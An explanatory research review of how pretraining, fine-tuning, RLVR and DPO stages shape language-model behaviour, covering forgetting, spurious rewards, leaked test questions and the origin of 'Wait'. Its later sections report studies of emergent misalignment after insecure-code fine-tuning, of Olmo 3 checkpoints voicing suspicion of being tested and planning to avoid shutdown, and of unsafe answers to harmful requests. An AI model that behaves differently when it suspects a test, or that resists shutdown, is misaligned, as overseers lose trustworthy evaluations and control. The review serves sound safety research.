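*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the fall in the learning rate matters more than the token count. Apart from noise, each training step in the one-weight model multiplies the weight by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ηh is greater than 2, the weight swings further from its best value at every step, so training can only settle where h is below 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 allows a curvature of up to 20, and 0.01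 allows up to 200. Lowering the rate therefore lets a model settle in places where small changes to its weights do more damage.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to random noise stayed flat during the constant period and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the amount of general ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' controlled runs don't settle the question either, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates.

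The result may help explain why, in EvoLM, models from complete runs learned maths better in SFT than checkpoints from the middle of a longer run. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. Models from complete runs could then do better on tests of the new material and worse on tests of everything else.

Developers may be able to limit how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less, even when they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changes to pretraining itself. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers pretrained nine versions of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model with different learning rates and weight decay, then fine-tuned each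 on six reasoning datasets. At each learning rate, more weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning, and the best base model did not always become the best fine-tuned model.

### Misalignment that arrives after the task is learned

Large changes can also happen within a few dozen steps. Betley et al. (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and used intermediate checkpoints to find when the harmful answers began.

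The researchers trained each open model on insecure code for about 40 steps, using two seeds, and trained a second copy on secure code for comparison. They planned to save a checkpoint every five steps, although most of the steps they reported are multiples of four. Each test used 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The models completed each sentence three times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code, to account for damage that any fine-tuning might do.

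Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more became misaligned with one. The table shows how far into training each of these seven runs was when the misalignment appeared.

| Last step before misalignment | Model | Seed | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 93.3% |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 100% |
| 12 | Qwen3-235B | 200 | 75.1% |
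| 24 | Qwen3-235B | 100 | 96.6% |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 87.2% |
| 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 100% |
| 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases, a developer could have stopped training early, avoided the measured misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A developer who saw only the final checkpoints would have wrongly concluded that learning to write insecure code and becoming broadly harmful went together. So would a developer who saved DeepSeek-V3.1 only at steps 20 and 40, since the model was already misaligned by step 20.

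The safe checkpoints may be less safe than they look. "No significant difference" can also mean that the difference was too small to detect with 720 answers. Under adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its copy trained on secure code.

The order of events also depends on what the model is learning. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. None could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep 90% of task performance. They attribute this to overlap between the training and the test, since dangerous medical advice is a form of the harm the test measures.

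OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give the researchers checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they tried a much lower learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, but it couldn't show when the misalignment would have begun.

### Three curves with one endpoint

Suppose that three models show some unwanted behaviour in 10% of their answers at the end of training. Let p be the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the rates, in per cent, followed these curves:

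- Steady rise: 10p
- Rise and fall: 10p + 80p(1 − p)
- Steady fall: 40 − 30p

| Training completed | Steady rise | Rise and fall | Steady fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 110%, if the curve continued | 11% | 2.2% | 7% |

The final models are equally bad, but another tenth of the same training would make the first slightly worse and nearly eliminate the problem in the second. A checkpoint from halfway through training would rule out the steady rise, but the other two curves would still be identical at the halfway and final checkpoints. A checkpoint from the start, or from a quarter of the way through, would distinguish them.

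### What happens between two checkpoints

Real studies often sample training much more thinly than this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for OLMo 2 1B's early training, but for one measurement on Olmo 3 7B it uses only five checkpoints, about 353,000 steps apart. The model processed roughly 1.5 trillion tokens between checkpoints.

Suppose a habit in Olmo 3 7B rises from 2% of answers at step 400,000 to 30%, then falls back to 2% by step 500,000. The checkpoints at about steps 353,000 and 705,000 would both show 2%, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would include one at about step 447,000, near the peak, but a researcher might dismiss a single high reading as an error.

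If a behaviour is visible for w steps, the checkpoints are s steps apart and the timing is random, the chance that at least one checkpoint catches it is

P = w/s if w is less than s, and 1 otherwise

If checkpoints are 353,000 steps apart, a behaviour that lasts 100,000 steps has a 28% chance of being present in one of them, and a behaviour that lasts 20,000 steps has a chance of under 6%.

Two low readings can rule out a high peak between them only if the behaviour changes slowly. Suppose that its rate can't change by more than r percentage points per step. To get as high as possible between readings of a and b, it would have to rise at full speed and then fall at full speed, which gives

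highest possible peak = (a + b + rs)/2

The imagined habit rises by 28 points in 50,000 steps, or 0.00056 points per step. With readings of 2% at both ends and a gap of 353,000 steps, the formula gives a highest possible peak of just over 100%, so the two readings don't limit how common the habit could have become between them. With a gap of 1,000 steps, the peak could be no higher than about 2.3%. Grokking and the misalignment experiments show that changes can be sudden, so researchers can't safely assume that r is small.

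Missing tests are easier to fill in later than missing checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy only every 10,000 steps for most of training, but they published checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so anyone can test the rest. If the developer never saved the intermediate weights, outsiders can only rerun the training, and the rise and fall may happen at a different point in the new run.

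### Does a behaviour still matter once it has gone?

Habits that disappeared before release arguably don't matter to people who use the finished model, if it has been tested thoroughly and nobody will train it further. Those habits can't affect them, and testing the final checkpoint is a more direct way to check for a habit than reconstructing the model's past. For instance, knowing that a network once memorised its sums doesn't change its answers after grokking.

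The objection is weaker when the lost behaviour was useful. Singh and colleagues found signs that in-context learning had faded because it was competing with memorisation for space in the network. Applying weight decay to the layers that store memorised information reduced the fading, but applying it to the attention layers, which compare different parts of the input, did not. A developer who saw only the final checkpoint would have had no reason to try either change.

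When a harmful behaviour disappears during training, the chance that it will return can depend on why it disappeared. Training may have removed the mechanism behind it, as in the last phase of grokking, or only made the model less likely to use it. Researchers can test for this by briefly training the released model on examples of the behaviour and comparing it with a control, a similar model that never had the behaviour. If the control needs 500 steps to acquire the behaviour and the released model needs only 50, some of the mechanism has probably survived. Earlier checkpoints help because researchers can learn from them which behaviours to test for, and may be able to use one from before the behaviour appeared as the control.

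Later training can also undo a change that seemed complete. Barez and colleagues' survey discusses "ungrokking", in which a network that has found a general solution goes back to memorising when trained further on too small a dataset. People who download open-weight models routinely train them further, on data the original developer never sees. Such a reversal can even happen during the developer's own training, as it did with Olmo 3's remarks about being tested.

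## Can an improvement seen after reinforcement learning be credited to it?

If a model solves 49% of a set of maths problems before reinforcement learning and 78% afterwards, reinforcement learning may not have taught it the maths. In 2025, researchers found that one popular model improved almost as much when a coin toss decided which of its answers to reward. The gain appeared during reinforcement learning but must have depended on something the model had learned earlier. It has been difficult to explain because the effects of reinforcement learning and earlier training are confounded.

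### How RLVR changes a model

The reward in RLVR is normally 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers in that group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. Training makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

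When a coin toss sets the rewards, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have a positive advantage, so there seems to be no reason for the model to get better.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

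| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Other models responded differently. OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama models gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and sometimes got worse.

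One difference was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it also made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have brought the score to

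0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half of the 21.4. OLMo 2 7B had no such habit to strengthen.

Shao and colleagues got a similar gain without any training by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen's result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Qwen's score before training therefore understated what it could already do, and any training that happened to bring out a better way of answering would look like a gain in ability.

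Code can't explain all of the gain, though. The team also tried rewarding wrong answers only if they contained no Python, and the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

### Leaked test questions

Qwen may have done well because its training data included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word.

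| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first part of each. Its recall disappeared on the two newest tests, which is strong evidence that the older questions were in its training data.

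If so, random rewards might only have made the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, every alternative to correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its maths.

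*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the model's middle layers retrieve memorized answers and its later layers adapt to the result. In its tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, but that group could also include questions the model learned to solve during RLVR.

Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. Such gains also appeared in later experiments with OLMo on newly generated problems. These results don't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues, because unstable training can produce a few large gains among many failures. Even for Qwen, the completion test shows only that the model had seen the questions. Measuring how much of the gain came from having seen them would require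 a version of Qwen pretrained without those questions, which outsiders don't have.

### Clipping

Another explanation involves a safeguard in GRPO called clipping. For each word, the algorithm compares the new probability with the old one:

ρ = new probability / old probability

Once ρ passes a limit, usually 1.2, the algorithm stops raising that word's probability. A word with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. A word at 90% can never reach it, because even a probability of 100% would give a ratio of only 1.11. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare words more than for common ones, which could strengthen a model's existing tendencies even if the rewards are random.

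In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement under random rewards to clipping. When they removed clipping in three different ways, the model didn't show the same improvement within 650 steps. But further runs without clipping varied greatly with the seed, and some did improve. Chen and colleagues calculated that clipping provides no useful learning signal under random rewards and mainly makes the model's answers less varied.

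*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that gains can happen without clipping, though clipping may make them more common. In one set of 55 OLMo 2 runs, clipping was switched on, but no word's ratio ever left the permitted range, so it never took effect. One of the runs with random rewards still improved from 16.0% to 85.5%.

Mao and colleagues also show why random rewards can change a model's average score. Without clipping, the updates average to zero over all possible sequences of random rewards, but each run gets only one sequence, so its weights drift in some direction. Suppose a model scores 10%, and drifting one way would raise its score to 60% while drifting the opposite way would lower it to 0%. If both are equally likely, the average score after training is 30%. How far a model's score rises or falls depends on what the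 model had learned before the drift began.

### A stronger starting model

Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. If a model answers eight times, a coin toss can reward at most two wrong answers when six are right, but up to six when only two are right.

Starting strength might explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than OLMo 2 7B, which began at 9.0%. But the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tested by Shao and colleagues began at 36.2%, almost the same as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Random rewards clearly helped only the Qwen model. Because those two models differ in size, design and training data, comparing them can't show what matters besides starting strength. Intermediate checkpoints allow a much closer comparison.

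### Same score, different potential

Mao and colleagues trained 25 pretraining and 12 midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with RLVR for 500 steps each. They used simple arithmetic word problems generated from templates and held back 200 for testing. Each checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones. The table shows the lowest and highest final scores for six of the checkpoints.

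| Checkpoint | Before RLVR | After correct rewards | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0–2.0% | 0–2.0% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% | 0–4.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5–55.0% | 1.5–4.0% |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2.0–13.0% |
| 5 billion into midtraining | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% |
| 50 billion into midtraining | 20.5% | 99.0–100% | 0–23.5% |

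The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens had the same accuracy before reinforcement learning, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. All four runs from the later checkpoint beat all four from the earlier one, by an average of 25.9 points. But with only four matched pairs, the paper's test can't give a p-value below 0.125. The best run from the checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens reached only 19.5%, so the potential for improvement didn't rise steadily with more training.

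Mao and colleagues call this potential reachability, meaning how far a model can improve from its current state with a given amount of training and a given set of permitted methods. In symbols,

Reach(θ₀) = maximum over permitted methods of E[score after training from θ₀]

where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint and E is the average over the random choices in training. Nobody can try every method, but the average result of any one permitted method gives a minimum. Random rewards are useful here because they contain no information about which answers are right. An average gain must therefore come from what the model already knows and what the prompts tell it.

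The definition uses an average, so the best run can be misleading. The best of eight runs will usually score higher than the best of four, and picking it requires the test answers. Random rewards raised the average score by more than 10 points at only three of the 12 midtraining checkpoints, although Mao and colleagues describe the midtraining checkpoints as "autodidactic", or self-taught. At the worst checkpoint, random rewards lowered the average by 11.8 points. Still, 15 of the 96 midtraining runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints.

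How much reinforcement learning can improve a checkpoint also depends on the task. At the 462-billion-token checkpoint, correct rewards barely improved arithmetic but raised the score on a test of looking up facts in the prompt from 3.0% to about 97%. In Olmo 3 7B, correct rewards again began to work before random ones, but large gains from random rewards came later in midtraining than in OLMo 2.

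### Two checkpoints trained on identical answers

Stronger models usually write better answers, so they also train on better material. To separate these effects, Mao and colleagues took OLMo 2 checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the team trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same coin-toss rewards for both. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and tosses, for 64 runs in all. This version of the training used no clipping.

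| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Median final score | Range of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 2.75% | 0.5–9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 11.5% | 1.5–80.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.5% | 0–14.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 19.0% | 10.5–57.0% |

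The midtraining checkpoint gained more on average from both sets. The number of rewarded wrong answers was the same for both learners, so it can't explain this. Chen and colleagues' account might still explain why the midtraining checkpoint did better with its own answers than with its predecessor's.

Results varied widely between runs. When the midtraining checkpoint learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, nine of its 16 runs ended below their starting score. Without the single run that reached 80%, the mean gain would fall from 4.5 points to 0.4. The result is more convincing when the midtraining checkpoint learned from its own answers, since 13 of 16 runs improved.

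Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests, and only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In that test, the midtraining checkpoint's score changed more than the pretraining checkpoint's, whether up or down, when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The evidence that midtraining made the model more responsive to random rewards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made improvement more likely.

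The scoring method matters even more. Some models answered the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take a number from the second. When the team scored only the text before the invented question, the pretraining checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the midtraining checkpoint's barely changed, at 14.5%. With this scoring, training lowered the pretraining checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it learned from, and raised the midtraining checkpoint's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two checkpoints still responded very differently to training, but the pretraining checkpoint no longer looked weak or unresponsive.

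The same issue could affect the two checkpoints that scored 3.5%. The later one may already have been solving more of the problems but losing credit because of what it wrote after the answer. If so, part of what it learned from correct rewards would have been to stop in the right place.

### A match between the model and the task

Random rewards might work best when the prompt brings out a skill the model already has. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last OLMo 2 midtraining checkpoint by replacing every training question with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning in 32 runs and removed it in 32 others.

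With the instruction, the best run rose from about 20% to 68.5% on real problems, even though it was trained on random tokens. Four runs gained more than 10 points, but eight fell to 5% or below, and the average score dropped slightly. Without the instruction, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Scores moved up or down by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the random tokens in the runs without it also excluded digits and words such as "solve".

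Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Four of eight runs gained more than 10 points with the instruction, and none did without it. Leaked questions can't have helped during this training, because the prompts contained no questions. The test problems were also new, although the model had probably seen many like them.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues, which found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning. The study attributes the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and the tests. The wide spread and the scoring problems in OLMo 2 support part of that criticism. But scoring quirks alone don't easily explain why the same procedure affects neighbouring checkpoints so differently.

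### Where "Wait" comes from

Checkpoints can also show whether reinforcement learning created a behavior or only made it more frequent. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. The word became several times more common during the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to check its own work.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of many open models and found that in Olmo 3 7B it appeared before reinforcement learning.

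| Stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| End of midtraining | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Final base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After RL-Zero (reinforcement learning on the base model) | 12.68 | 84.9% |

Midtraining made the word about 100 times as common, and RL-Zero multiplied its frequency by another 2.5. Someone who had only the base model and the RL-Zero model could see that reinforcement learning hadn't introduced the word, but not whether it came from pretraining or midtraining. The likely source is the worked reasoning that Ai2 put into the midtraining data. Kou and colleagues didn't repeat midtraining without that reasoning, so they can trace the increase to midtraining but can't prove which examples caused it.

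Other models support the same conclusion. The team examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never wrote "Wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed rare in 17 of them. One 32-billion-weight model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote the word four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word after fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. The exception among the 18 runs started from Qwen3 4B, whose pretraining data may have included such examples.

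The effect of reinforcement learning on an inherited habit depends on the recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with their own version of GRPO for 400 steps, and the rate of "Wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value. Ai2's recipe had raised it to 1.58 times by the same step. In another experiment, they taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" through SFT and then applied reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "Wait" no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens, so the word's frequency in the final model would not reveal that SFT had taught it.

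A model can write "Wait" more often without correcting itself more often. To test whether the word marked mistakes, the team gave partial solutions, with and without a deliberate error, to Olmo 3. RL-Zero raised the chance of "Wait" after an error from 47.1% to 73.7%, and after correct work from 19.9% to 25.4%. The model already used the word before reinforcement learning, but the training made it a better sign of a mistake.

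### Dividing the credit

Mao and colleagues' arithmetic results show why a gain can't always be divided between training stages. The table gives average scores for the same two OLMo 2 checkpoints, this time with each model learning from its own answers during RLVR.

| Starting checkpoint | No RLVR | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 6.8% | 82.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | 40.3% | 99.4% |

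Random-reward training added 4.3 points without midtraining and 26.8 points after it. Midtraining alone added 11. The two stages' separate effects add up to 15.3 points, but together they raised the score by 37.8. The remaining 22.4 or so points appeared only when the model had both stages, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary. These figures are averages over only eight runs, and half of the midtraining runs produced nearly all of the gain.

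Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points to one checkpoint's score and 85.9 to the other's, so reinforcement learning clearly made a large difference in both cases. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better arithmetic, because up to 39 of the 79.5 points could have come from the model no longer losing credit by inventing another question.

Comparing finished models from different developers couldn't have shown this interaction, because they differ in too many ways. The two OLMo 2 checkpoints share a design and 3.9 trillion tokens of training, and only 5 billion tokens separate them. Those 5 billion tokens included problems similar to the test, and the learning rate had started to fall. Either change could have made the model more responsive, although the learning rate would have fallen by only about a tenth if it dropped evenly over the 50 billion tokens.

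Researchers could test the effect of the data directly by using random rewards to train two of Ai2's Olmo 3 7B branches, the one that emphasized maths, code and reasoning and the one that left them out. If random rewards improved only the first, the difference in data would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment for Qwen would require checkpoints from before and after it was trained on the leaked questions.

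## Which training stage produced a given behaviour?

Safety researchers also struggle to attribute a model's behaviour to a single training stage. Ai2 publishes a checkpoint of Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training, so several groups have measured how often each checkpoint helps with harmful requests, plans to avoid shutdown or mentions that it may be under test. Most of these behaviours became more frequent in some stages and less frequent in others.

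### Remarks about being tested

Bharadwaj and Kirk took their method from the study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The two organisations ran open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks and used another language model to flag any explicit reasoning about whether the prompt was a test. Newer models reasoned this way more often. The rate nearly doubled from Olmo 3 32B Think to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR. The extra RLVR is the obvious cause of that increase, but comparing these two models can't show which training stage first produced the behaviour.

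To find out, Bharadwaj and Kirk applied the same judging rules to earlier checkpoints. Their 444 prompts came from five benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmful tasks for AI agents. Remarks about testing were rare at the end of pretraining, common during SFT, much rarer after DPO and more common again during RLVR. At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, about 1.2% of the coherent reasoning contained such remarks. The rate was already high at the first SFT checkpoint they tested and fell slightly over the rest of SFT. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR, it rose about 1.5-fold on average and 2 to 2.5-fold on Fortress, whose realistic, detailed prompts drew the fewest remarks.

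A commenter on their post pointed out that the average rate was already about 15% at step 0 of SFT, which is the finished base model. The rate had therefore risen more than tenfold between the last pretraining checkpoint and the start of SFT. The commenter ran the published code on the midtraining and long-context checkpoints and reported that the long-context stage explained most of the jump. This is one informal rerun, but if the result holds up, much of the habit came from a stage meant to teach the model to handle long documents, and less came from SFT than this account suggests.

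Bharadwaj and Kirk also searched the training data and found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets, so they could compare different responses to the same prompts.

| Response | Written by | Share with a remark about testing |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| Preferred in DPO | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| Rejected in DPO | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

The behaviour's rate in the SFT examples is 21%, so an increase during SFT is unsurprising. One weakness is that the tests used the 32B model, but Ai2 labels these datasets as being for the 7B model.

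### Why did DPO lower the rate?

The preferred responses in the DPO data contained five times as many remarks about testing as the rejected ones, yet the model made fewer such remarks after DPO. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to leave them out because 92% of the preferred responses contained none. That explanation would make sense for SFT, but DPO trains on the contrast between two responses and does not simply imitate the preferred one.

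A commenter made this objection with a deliberately crude model, in which the only thing a response can do is include a remark or leave it out. Suppose that a share a of preferred responses include one, and a share b of rejected responses do, independently of each other. Pairs in which both responses include a remark, or neither does, teach the model nothing. Minimising the DPO loss over the remaining pairs gives

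new odds = old odds × [a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]^(1/β)

where the odds are the rate of remarks divided by 1 minus the rate, and β sets how closely DPO holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With a = 8%, b = 1.6% and β = 1, the odds rise 5.3-fold, so a model that made remarks in 20% of its transcripts would end at 57%. A different β changes the size of the effect but not its direction. In this simple model, DPO should have made the remarks more common.

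The commenter concedes that real DPO is more complicated because it makes whole responses more or less likely, so a remark can become rarer because of something else that tends to accompany it. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot compares Olmo 3's reasoning at each training stage and reports that open self-doubt disappeared after DPO. Thoughts like "maybe this is a test" might belong to the same hesitant style and have disappeared with it. Researchers could check by deleting every remark about testing from both responses in each preference pair and then repeating DPO. If such remarks still became rarer in the model's reasoning, the remarks in the DPO data could not be the reason.

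Another commenter worried that a change of judge might have produced part of the jump between the base model and SFT. A draft paper in the project's code repository said that the team had used three judge models, because one became unavailable, and that comparisons between some stages were not strictly calibrated. The reply was that this note came from an outdated report and that the published results use a single judge, GPT-5 mini, at every stage. That answers the objection, but a fixed judge can still be more accurate on some checkpoints than on others.

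The fall after DPO may also depend on what counts as a remark. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three stages of the 32B model on two other benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, and found similar rates after SFT and DPO but a much higher rate after RLVR. It also used GPT-5 mini as the judge, but counted a transcript only if the judge both concluded that the model suspected an evaluation and classified the suspicion as about a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk counted any transcript from which the judge could quote a relevant passage. As a commenter pointed out, some of those passages are about a user probing the AI's limits, which is closer to spotting a jailbreak attempt than a safety evaluation. If DPO mainly removed passages of that kind, both results could be right.

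The two studies agree about RLVR, but neither explains why it had this effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict what an evaluator will reward, and that recognising evaluations is a by-product. Testing this would require the answers that Olmo 3 generated during RLVR, which Ai2 has not released.

### Do the remarks change what the model does?

A rise in these remarks would matter most if they made the model refuse more often in tests than in ordinary use. Comparing transcripts with and without them can exaggerate this effect, because blatantly harmful prompts tend to produce both remarks and refusals. Suppose a model refuses one prompt 90% of the time and another 50%, whether or not it mentions a test. If it answers each prompt 100 times and mentions a test in 40 answers to the first and 10 to the second, it will refuse in 82% of the answers with a remark and 66% of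 those without, a 16-point gap due entirely to the difference between the prompts.

Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared answers to the same Fortress question. Refusals were more common in answers with remarks than in those without. This gap seemed to grow during RLVR, though the estimates varied greatly from checkpoint to checkpoint, and it showed no clear pattern during SFT.

Other researchers have added or removed the remarks, and the review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks into models' reasoning and found little effect on the models' answers, while the Goodfire study found that remarks caused extra refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on Fortress. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has affected alignment tests of its o3 model.

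In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, Feng and colleagues identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held those neurons at their usual values. Holding 5,000 of them nearly eliminated mentions of a test, and refusals fell as they held more neurons. But refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4% with 30,000 neurons held. Holding randomly chosen neurons instead lowered that rate only to 54.5%.

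By their estimate, the loss of the written remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to an internal refusal signal, and the rest from unspoken awareness or other internal changes. The same neurons therefore affect both the remarks and the refusals, at least in QwQ-32B. A training stage that strengthened these neurons could make both more common without the remarks causing the refusals.

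The content of a remark matters too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks about a test of the model's abilities from remarks about a test of its safety limits. Qwen3 32B complied with Fortress requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted the request as a test of its abilities. A training stage that replaced one kind of remark with the other would change the model's behaviour considerably without changing the overall rate of remarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six measures of evaluation awareness barely correlate across open models, so a stage that raises one measure need not raise the others.

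### Unsafe answers

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
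| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

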